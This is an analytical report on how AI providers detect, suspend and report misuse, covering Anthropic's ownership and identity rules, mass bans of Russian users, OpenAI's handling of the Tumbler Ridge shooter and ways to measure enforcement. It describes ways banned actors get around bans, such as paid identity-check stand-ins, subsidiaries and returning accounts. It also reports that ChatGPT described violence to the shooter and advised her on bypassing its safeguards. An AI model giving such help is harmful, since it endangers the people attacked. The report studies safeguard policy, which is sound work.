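Enforcement costs the provider money too, because people who break its rules often pay for access. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that, before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year had come from customers who were violating its terms. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, calculates that this came to between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion over nine months. It adds that Anthropic counts such payments as revenue until it restricts the customer, and that finding and investigating violations takes time.

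A slow investigation is therefore profitable in the short run, though that doesn't mean Anthropic delays bans for the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company told investors tighter restrictions could slow its growth. Anthropic has tightened them anyway. But a provider that judged its enforcement team by lost revenue would give the team a reason to act late.

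### The ownership rule

Anthropic's September 2025 rule against majority-owned companies covers both direct and indirect ownership. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or work with intelligence services even if its staff don't want to. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation.

Anthropic's rule against companies under majority Chinese control stops a suspended company from returning through a foreign subsidiary. Without the rule, a company that lost its accounts in China could apply again through a subsidiary in Singapore, and Anthropic would have to prove misconduct a second time. Singapore is a realistic example because the Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

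But prompts seldom reveal who owns a customer, and corporate records can hide the owner. Anthropic says MiniMax's shell company had no obvious links to its parent. In July 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relayed reports that ByteDance and Ant Financial had kept access, partly through overseas subsidiaries. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing violators' accounts worldwide.

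Providers can easily exclude a company that discloses its owners, but one that conceals them may keep its access for months. A subsidiary that discloses its owners can't appeal by arguing that it did nothing wrong, because the ownership rule doesn't depend on conduct.

### Identity checks

Anthropic's help page on identity checks dates from 13 April 2026, according to Diffchecker's comparison of two versions, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Users asked to verify their identity must show an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona Identities, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, and promises not to train its models on them.

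Most users never have to complete an identity check. Anthropic says it can require one when its systems detect signs of potential abuse, such as unauthorised resale or access from unsupported countries like China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check, but users get several attempts, for instance if a photograph is blurred, and can then ask for help. Anthropic may still ban users who pass, either for earlier violations or for having created the account in an unsupported location.

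An identity check is harder for a banned person to get around than a request for an email address, because most people have only one legal identity. It is weaker against a reseller, who can pay someone else to complete the check. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed Indonesians who earned about $1 to $2 per account, while whoever had recruited them earned roughly another dollar. Buyers will have paid more, since the brokers have other expenses and want a profit. Still, if the labour costs $3, the check adds little to the cost of an account that a business uses every day.

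Passing an identity check shows that a real person took part, but not that this person will use the account. The Indonesians Cheng interviewed didn't know who would use the accounts. If Anthropic later bans such an account, it may shut out the villager whose document it has on file, while the buyer pays for another person's document.

According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows Anthropic to ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for identity documents and biometric data, but this change doesn't apply to business subscriptions. An actor posing as a company may therefore face different checks from one posing as an individual.

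### The suspensions of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Claude users in Hong Kong and Russia began to report that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. Claude isn't available in either place, and many of the users had been connecting through VPNs. Inc. Russia describes paying customers who had used the same foreign network address for more than a year. Staff of the Russian technology companies Yandex and Sber were among those who published their suspension notices, which referred to suspicious signals and offered an appeal.

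It isn't clear how many people in Russia this first wave affected. Inc. Russia reported mass suspensions, and Jin's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026), published on 3 October, also included Russia in the wave. But CNews, in *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), found no mass complaints from Russians at the time and thought the country might avoid the suspensions.

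Many users concluded that Anthropic had started to ban people for using VPNs. Anthropic had announced no such policy, and its existing rules are enough to explain many of the suspensions, because a person in Moscow is not allowed to use Claude, even without a VPN. Most of the suspensions may therefore have been correct under the rules, even if the users had only used Claude to write code.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a suspension was correct. In AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, a writer for the Russian site says that Anthropic suspended him although he always connected through the same Finnish IP address and paid with his own Uzbek card. Both countries are on Anthropic's list of supported countries. He says that Anthropic rejected his appeal within three days, and he suspects that he was suspended as part of a search for Chinese AI companies. But an IP address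 and a card don't establish where someone lives, and if he was in Russia, the suspension was correct.

Later in October, people with Russian passports outside Russia began to complain of bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He said Anthropic banned him as soon as he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One of them published a notice citing "a large number of signals", almost the same wording Belo had received in April.

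Anthropic did not comment on these complaints, and its policy mentions regions but not citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out that no independent evidence shows that nationality alone led to the bans.

| Question | What Anthropic has said | What users and others infer |
|---|---|---|
| Are VPNs forbidden? | It may ban accounts created in an unsupported location, and has announced no separate rule on VPNs | Using a VPN leads to a ban |
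| Does a Russian passport lead to a ban? | Signs of access from Russia can lead to an identity check, and failing it leads to a ban | The passport itself leads to a ban |
| How many people lost access? | No total for the autumn | About 90% of active accounts in Russia faced restrictions |
| Why in October? | No explanation | Distillation, or preparations for the sale of shares |

The timing of the bans is evidence that the passport mattered, if the users described it accurately. But Anthropic asks for documents when it already suspects an account, so the people who upload a passport aren't a random group of Russians abroad, and the passport may have been the last of several signals. Users who passed the check also had little reason to post about it.

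Other reports suggest that a passport from an unsupported country doesn't by itself determine whether a user keeps access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes holders of Chinese passports who kept their access, and one who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. A Russian user lost his account after showing his passport and got it back about three hours after appealing, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Забанили после загранпаспорта*. He says he works from Russia through a VPN, so the ban was probably right and reinstating him a mistake.

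The 90% figure comes from Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI, a Russian AI company. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) quotes him as saying that nine in ten active users from Russia had faced some restriction, from an identity check to a full ban, and that fewer than 5% of those asked to verify themselves had succeeded. CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports that his company based this on industry contacts, social media and a survey of paying users. People who had lost access were probably more likely to mention it, so the true share may be lower. CNews overstates the estimate in its headline, which reports that up to 90% of accounts lost access altogether. The estimate excludes Russians who live abroad, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic banned emigrants by mistake.

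### Who bears the mistakes

Emigrants, travellers and VPN users share many features with people trying to return after a ban. A traveller may log in from one country and pay with a card from another. A VPN user shares an IP address with strangers, and an emigrant holds a passport from a country where they no longer live.

In an invented example, a provider checks 100,000 new accounts for three signals: a VPN address, a card from a different country than the login, and an identity document from an unsupported country. Of these accounts, 1,000 belong to banned actors, 1,000 to emigrants in supported countries, and 98,000 to everyone else.

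| Signals needed for a ban | Banned actors caught | Emigrants banned | Others banned | Share of bans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 300 | 200 (20%) | 49 (0.05%) | 55% |
| At least two | 700 | 600 (60%) | 980 (1%) | 31% |
| Any one | 950 | 1,000 (100%) | 19,600 (20%) | 4% |

If the provider requires two signals for a ban instead of three, it catches 400 more actors but bans about 1,330 more innocent people. If it requires only one, it bans every emigrant and a fifth of everyone else.

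The most cautious rule makes the fewest mistakes, but an emigrant is 400 times as likely as another legitimate user to be affected by one. As with the security tester who starts a new job, the signals often have a common cause. Someone who has recently moved may keep a card from the old country and use a VPN to read news from home. Requiring more signals therefore protects emigrants much less than it protects most users. A provider that looked only at its overall error rate wouldn't notice the difference.

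Matching by content can have a similar effect on researchers. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей* (title shortened), a 2026 article on the Russian site iXBT, reports the case of Jiahao Shao, a doctoral student in Hong Kong. He claims that Anthropic's systems mistook his research for the training of a rival model, then ended his sessions and moved him to an older version of Claude. He said he had used Claude to manage the work while an open model wrote the training examples. Anthropic hadn't commented, and the headline about mass blocking is based only on his account. Hong Kong is also an unsupported region, so Anthropic could have closed his account for that reason even if it was wrong about the research.

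A mistaken ban also harms an honest user more than a reseller, who can buy another verified account for a few dollars. An emigrant has one passport and can't open a second account without breaking the rules. It would therefore make sense for a provider to ask for proof of residence before banning someone over the country that issued their document. Anthropic's help page lists passports, driving licences and identity cards, but doesn't mention visas or residence permits. The man in New Zealand had a visa that could have shown where he lived, but by his account Anthropic banned him before he could present it.

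## Telling police, other companies and the public

When a provider suspends an account, it normally tells only the account holder. The information may also be useful to police who could stop an attack, a messaging company dealing with the same scammers, the victim of an intrusion, or the public. The provider has to decide separately whether to tell each of them, because a mistake would do different harm in each case.

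### Why reporting someone needs its own threshold

A user who is wrongly banned loses a service and can appeal, but a provider that wrongly reports someone to the police can't take the report back. The police may visit the user, and depending on the country, the visit may end in a conversation, a search, a psychiatric assessment or an arrest. If the provider wrongly withholds a report, people can die. Both mistakes are worse than the equivalent mistakes in suspending accounts, so the right threshold for reporting could be higher or lower than the one for a ban.

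Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the account holders will later attack someone. If the provider reports everyone, police receive 999 mistaken reports for each correct one. If it reports only the people its reviewers flag, and they flag eight of the ten along with 2% of the rest, police receive about 208 reports, and just under 4% of them concern a future attacker.

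Whether 4% is enough depends partly on what police can do. If failing to report an attacker does 49 times as much harm as a wrongful report, the threshold under the formula given earlier is 2%, and the provider should report all 208 people. But a report prevents harm only if police can find the person and have grounds to act. If they could stop one attack in ten, the preventable harm would fall from 49 to 4.9 times the harm of a wrongful report, and the threshold would rise to about 17%, so 4% would no longer be enough.

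A provider needs less evidence to warn the victim of an intrusion, because the victim only has to check its own systems. In the November 2025 espionage case, Anthropic notified affected organisations while it was still investigating.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out separate tests for bans and police reports. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context, and OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately if they find a bannable offence. It notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so it does not report most bans for violence to them. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent of possible acute distress. In April 2026 it was planning a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

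### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

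OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether she had violated the usage policy and whether to refer her to police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time.

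Accounts of the internal discussion differ. On 20 February The Wall Street Journal reported that the posts included scenarios of gun violence and that employees had considered alerting the authorities (cited in insauga, *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says*, 2026). British Columbia later went further, alleging in a lawsuit that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leadership declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*). No court has ruled on that claim. If it is true, OpenAI's leadership applied a stricter test for referral than the reviewers who had read the chats.

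Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban and continued to use ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but the company found the second account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with police. The province alleges that OpenAI held her name, email address, IP addresses and approximate location for both accounts. That information could have helped OpenAI match the accounts and given police a lead.

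Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province also claims "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can yet know whether this is true. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions unanswered questions about earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms. If officers already had concerns, they might have acted on a report from OpenAI, or they might have learned little from it. The RCMP's criminal investigation was still open in July, and a coroner's inquest was to follow.

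### OpenAI's revised criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police under its revised criteria if it discovered the account today. The old criteria required planning, but the new ones allow for a risk of imminent violence even when the user never discusses the target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

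The letter is dated 26 February, 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so at least some of it came before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned while the stricter referral test applied. A provider that lowers its referral threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, because the people involved may still be dangerous.

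Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police. His apology doesn't settle whether the decision was unreasonable given the evidence available in June 2025. The chat logs should help outsiders judge this, but OpenAI fought to keep them sealed.

### The lawsuits

Families, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI in the United States. Witnesses announced 30 new lawsuits at the start of September, after mediation ended. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, accused the company of walking away from the talks. On 21 September, the province filed its own case in San Francisco against OpenAI and Altman. The province alleges negligence, a defective product and aiding a mass shooting, and seeks compensation for costs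 that include a new school.

The claim about the product concerns what ChatGPT wrote, and a report to police would not have changed that. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had vividly described violence to Van Rootselaar and advised her on getting around its safeguards. In November, after losing an election, the province's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming government to continue the lawsuit. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) covers both her appeal and the magazine's second report.

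British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On 3 December Jaqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the chat logs released on 8 December. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on stored communications as grounds against release. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026) reports that she withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives.

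### What Canadian law would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Under the bill, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill sets penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or 5% for the most serious offences.

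Canada's online safety bill would require providers to publish safety plans with their risk assessments, their safety measures and evidence that the measures work, but it would not require them to notify police. British Columbia had asked for that requirement. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, told Sharma, the province's attorney general, that the government preferred guidelines on what companies should report.

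Sharma also wanted changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, agreed that no change was needed. He told CityNews in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that the bill would make cases like these easier to argue in court by giving AI companies defined legal duties. By about the start of December, the bill was before a House of Commons committee. After appearing there, Miller told reporters that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

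Canada's Parliament is also considering a bill on police access to data, which would make electronic service providers keep more metadata about their customers and sometimes let officials demand information without a warrant. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) describes objections from more than 20 civil society groups and amendments the Senate proposed in late November. The bill would help police who already suspect someone, but in June 2025 it was OpenAI that had the suspicion.

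Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The threat doesn't have to be imminent, so the duty to report can arise earlier than it would under OpenAI's test. Whether the duty covers private chats depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service, the same unsettled question that arises under Article 17.

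### Queries about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had suspended accounts over queries about poisons and biological weapons without notifying the authorities. OpenAI's published test permits this, because the company commits to notifying police only of a risk that is both credible and imminent. A request can break the usage policy without meeting that test when nothing in the conversation points to a victim or a date.

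That test suits a threatened shooting better than a biological weapon. OpenAI expects that someone would need weeks or months of probing to get help with such a weapon, so the danger might not look imminent until most of the work was done. Waiting that long would lose the main advantage of detecting the danger early. But most people who ask about toxins are presumably students, writers or worried parents, and a local police officer would struggle to tell them from someone dangerous.

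A lower threshold would make more sense if the report went to a national agency with scientists on its staff. They could dismiss most cases without contacting anyone, which would greatly reduce the harm of a mistaken report. The provider could first describe the request and hand over the person's name only if the scientists thought the request was serious.

### Arguments for and against wider reporting

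A ban alone can leave a dangerous person less closely watched than before. The provider no longer sees what the person writes, unless it recognises them when they return, and nobody else knows there was a reason for concern. Keeping the account open to watch the person would be worse if the model kept helping them, so supporters of wider reporting want the provider to tell others about the concern when it closes the account.

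In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante argues for a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals must report some patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies set their own thresholds for reporting and face no penalty when they get them wrong, which she thinks will continue to favour inaction. She has a point about incentives, because a company that reports too many users will upset its customers, while few people will learn of a report it didn't make.

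The comparison with banks and doctors is weaker when it comes to evidence. A bank knows who its customer is and sees real payments, and a doctor can question the patient. A provider sees text, which may be fiction, a joke, a research question or something a person wrote in distress. Canadian banks also report to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses what it receives before passing anything to police. Giansante mentions that Altman and the AI minister reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would add a similar filter.

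The most obvious objection to reporting users to police is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, and every report exposes some of that to the state. In some countries, police might use a report about violent language to pursue a dissident. A provider with customers worldwide therefore can't apply one referral rule everywhere without considering who will receive the information.

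A broad duty could also send police too many false reports, as in the example above. For both reasons, Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rejects a rule that would cover every disturbing conversation, but he objects equally to a private threshold that nobody can examine. Large fines for missed reports, with no penalty for needless ones, would increase the number of false reports, because companies would send police almost everything. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a similar prediction about the fines in the Canadian bill.

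Fear of the police might also stop people from asking for help. Someone who has violent thoughts but would never act on them may benefit from being told to call a crisis line, but won't get that advice if they stay silent. Those who do intend harm can move to a model that runs on their own computer. If they do, police will receive fewer useful reports. Nobody appears to have measured how large these effects would be. The risk is a good reason for providers to tell users plainly when they will contact police, and to keep the criteria for doing so narrow enough to exclude ordinary despair.

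### What a structured assessment does

OpenAI says it uses "structured criteria" to assess the small number of cases that might involve serious harm, but it has not listed the criteria. In a structured assessment, assessors generally answer a fixed set of narrow questions instead of judging whether someone seems dangerous. They consider whether the person has a grievance against anyone, whether they have named a target, looked for a weapon or taken a practical step toward causing harm, and whether anything in their life holds them back.

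This should make two reviewers more likely to reach the same conclusion, and it leaves a record that a third can check. It also helps reviewers judge whether someone is dangerous separately from whether they have made a threat. Someone may threaten a colleague in a rage and do nothing, while someone else may study the colleague's routine and never write a threat.

Clinicians have used this approach for decades. One well-known tool, the HCR-20, covers 20 factors drawn from a person's history, present condition and future circumstances. The clinician weighs them with professional judgement instead of adding up a score. Clinicians can interview the person and read their records, but a provider's reviewer may have only the chats. Missing information is not reassuring, since a user who never mentions a gun may own one. OpenAI's revised criteria allow for such gaps, but this leads to more reports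 about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

A structured form can't fix a bad rule for deciding when to refer a case. If the province's account of June 2025 is right, the reviewers and the leadership disagreed about how much risk justified a referral, not about what the user had written. A provider should decide in advance who can overrule a recommendation to refer, and require that person to write down why.

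### How information moves between companies

Each company sees a different part of the same scam. An AI provider may see the scammer write a message, a messaging service sees it arrive, and a bank sees the victim's payment. In the Cambodian case, WhatsApp gave OpenAI the first lead. After investigating, OpenAI passed further "threat signals" to industry partners and authorities.

Information exchanges between companies can build on one another. For example, an AI provider might send a messaging service a phone number found in a scammer's chats. The service might then find ten accounts registered from the same device and send back their numbers, which the provider can search for in its own logs. Each step can uncover more of the network, but it can also spread an early mistake to more accounts.

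Anthropic shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which leaves it free to decide case by case. What a recipient can do depends on what it gets:

| What the provider shares | What the recipient can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious domains, server addresses and file fingerprints | Block them or search its own systems | Innocent websites may share a server |
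| Email addresses, phone numbers and payment details | Find the actor's other accounts | The details may be stolen, or may have passed to a new owner |
| Prompt templates and working habits | Recognise similar behaviour | Unrelated people may have copied them |
| A judgement about who is responsible | Decide which cases to examine first | The recipient may repeat it as independent confirmation |

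Companies sometimes hash phone numbers before exchanging them, so that each can look for matches without reading the other's list. This protects the numbers less than it seems to, because there are few enough possible phone numbers that a computer can hash them all and see which one produces a given hash.

Several organisations help companies share information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to advanced AI. Information sharing and analysis centres do similar work for computer security within an industry such as banking. Many security teams mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four labels that runs from "red", for named recipients only, to "clear", for anyone. The labels have no legal force by themselves, so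 senders have to trust recipients to follow them.

### What privacy and competition law allow

Privacy law generally allows disclosure in emergencies. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when covered services may voluntarily give the government the contents of users' communications, but makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's test resembles that exception, which may be one reason the company requires a threat to be imminent. It is less clear how far the act covers conversations between a person and a model, because Congress wrote it in 1986 with messages between people in mind.

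Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then write to inform the person whose information it disclosed. In June 2025, OpenAI's privacy policy for users in Canada allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, so privacy rules seem to have allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar without requiring it to.

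Sharing user data with another company is harder to justify as an emergency. Under the EU's data protection law, a provider may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it must share only what that purpose requires and weigh the effect on the person. Sending a scammer's phone number to a messaging service could pass that test, but sending the scammer's whole chat history, including victims' replies, probably would not.

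The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share technical signs of an attack, provided they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so a provider should check that it is in force before relying on it. Because the act was written for computer security, its definitions cover a malicious server address but probably not a list of fake journalists.

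Competition law mainly applies here when rivals share commercial plans or agree on whom to serve. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause a problem, because the information is technical and has little to do with prices or output. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to ban the same customers would be much riskier. It is safer for companies to exchange evidence and decide separately whom to ban. This is also fairer to users, because one provider's mistake then doesn't automatically shut a person out of every other service.

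### Publishing a case

Private sharing reaches only the companies and agencies that the provider already knows. A public report can also reach a small business with no security team, someone who has just paid a fake police fine, or an editor who has received an article from an invented journalist. It lets outsiders check at least some of the provider's evidence, and other researchers may recognise the same actor in their own material.

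The actor reads the report too. Fake websites and malicious domains are usually safe to publish once the provider has banned the accounts, since the actor already knows about them and now has to replace them. Revealing how the provider noticed the accounts is riskier, as it also is in a suspension notice, because the actor can change whatever gave them away. Stop News, for example, used far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it.

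Publishing a report can also help the actor it describes. An influence operation with almost no readers may gain its first real audience from the report, and a contractor can show the coverage to a client as proof of success. A provider can limit this by describing the methods, giving accurate figures on how few people responded and quoting the propaganda only briefly.

A provider that finds a possible attacker has no comparable reason to publish the person's name or conversations. Police need the details, but the public would mostly learn the name of someone who may have done nothing. Providers could instead publish how many users they referred to police, in which countries, and how many referrals led officers to a real danger. These totals would give an individual attacker almost no help in avoiding detection, though a provider could count the referrals that uncovered a real danger only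 if police told it what they found. O'Leary promised to work with Canada on transparency about OpenAI's reports to police.

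## Judging whether suspensions work

Threat reports normally end with the ban and seldom cover what the actor did next, so readers can't tell how much difference the ban made. The number of accounts closed is a poor measure of this, because closing a single account can prevent a great deal of harm, while closing thousands can fail to reduce misuse if the people behind them return within a day or if the model was of little use to them.

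### Five outcomes to measure

Five outcomes together would show whether suspensions work. No provider appears to publish regular statistics on any of them, although some give details about individual cases.

| Outcome | What a provider would record | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first misuse to ban | Dates of the first prohibited request, the first lead and the ban | Anthropic gave the month of detection and the length of the investigation for the November 2025 espionage case; OpenAI dates some requests but rarely its bans |
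| Harm before the ban | Victims, money lost, data stolen, audience reached | Anthropic counts victims in several intrusion cases; both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale |
| Time until the actor returns | Date of the next account, or of the last search that found none | Single cases such as Stop News, but no rates |
| Added cost to the actor | Price of replacement accounts, days of work lost | Almost nothing; Microsoft described how one group reacted |
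| Harm avoided | Harm expected with the model, minus harm the actor does with other tools | Nothing |

A provider should report the time to a ban separately for intrusions, scams and influence operations. A surge of spam accounts that software closes within an hour would lower a combined average and make investigators look faster, even if they were taking longer to catch spies.

The harm done before a ban is easiest to count in intrusion cases. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen API keys had 42 targets, gained internal access to at least 14 of them, and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. These figures show that Anthropic stopped the campaign late, but they don't measure how much of the damage depended on Claude. Anthropic calls the additional harm an actor does with AI "uplift" and mostly describes it in words rather than numbers.

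Banned actors who return are hard to count, because a provider that finds no new account can't tell whether the actor gave up or hid better. Providers could estimate the number using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a provider bans 100 clusters of accounts and finds through its own searches that 30 of the actors behind them returned within six months. Tips from other companies identify 20 returning actors, 12 of whom the provider had already found. The provider had therefore found 60% of the actors the other companies identified. If it found the same share of all returning actors, about 50 came back. The true number is probably higher, because an actor careless enough for one company to notice is more likely to be noticed by another.

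The price of resold accounts could roughly measure how much suspensions add to the cost of access. If bans make access scarce, resellers should charge more, although greater demand would also raise prices. In its lawsuit over stolen Azure keys, Microsoft seized a website used by the group it was suing and reported that some members then turned on each other. This suggests the seizure disrupted the group for a while, but not that its members stopped.

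Harm avoided matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Let *h* be the harm an actor does per day with the model, *T* the number of days the ban keeps the actor out, and *s* the share of the harm that the actor can still do with other tools. Then

harm avoided = *h* × *T* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a scam network defrauds ten people a day and loses access to a provider's model for 30 days. If the network can keep up 80% of its work with another model, the suspension spares 60 people. A provider that ignored other tools would put the figure at 300.

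Suspending an account removes an actor's access to the model but not its other assets, such as an audience, which can matter more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user who generated seven social media posts from one prompt on behalf of Rybar, a Russian network with a large following. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

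### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The largest published dataset on suspended accounts covers computer intrusion. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected those with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

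The 832 accounts are therefore a non-random subset of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. An attacker who used Claude for weeks would leave plenty of detail, while someone banned after two requests might not leave enough to be included. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, also describes the 832 as a subset. Neither text gives the total number of bans, so outsiders can't tell whether the study covers most of them or a small fraction.

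Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched it to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. It then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor wanted, and the actual or potential impact.

Many risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, to avoid missing cases that are dangerous in only some respects. Multiplication would rate as harmless a novice who accidentally builds a working exploit that spreads by itself, because there is no malicious intent, and a criminal who writes working malware, if it has no known victim yet. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

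The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The study also found that people asked for somewhat less help with malware development and phishing, and more help finding accounts inside networks they had already entered. Preparation was still far more common overall, with 560 accounts using Claude for malware development and only 54 using it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

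Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. A hypothetical example shows that it could explain the entire rise. Suppose 10,000 malicious accounts are active in each half of the year, and 2,000 of them are medium or high risk. In the first half, the provider catches 2% of the low-risk accounts (160) and 4% of the riskier ones (80), so a third of the accounts it catches are medium or high risk. In the second half, it improves its detection and catches 10% of the riskier accounts (200), but still only 160 low-risk ones. The share of medium- and high-risk accounts rises to 56%, although the population of attackers hasn't changed.

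Successful suspensions could also raise the share of risky accounts, even as total misuse fell, if they discouraged amateurs and left only determined attackers. A better model could raise the scores too, because they depend partly on how much the model contributed. Anthropic's safety classifiers also feed into the scores, so changing the classifiers could affect which accounts enter the sample and how they score.

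Guru and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. They give percentages for the two halves of the year but no totals, so the number could have fallen. They also treat each account as one actor, so a few actors with many accounts could shift the result. Someone like the Bangladeshi fake news writer with 29 accounts could be counted 29 times.

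Their robustness test doesn't address this problem because it compares accounts with each other rather than tracking changes over time. When they removed technical skill from the score, the ranking of the accounts barely changed, which is good evidence that skill alone doesn't determine who ranks highest.

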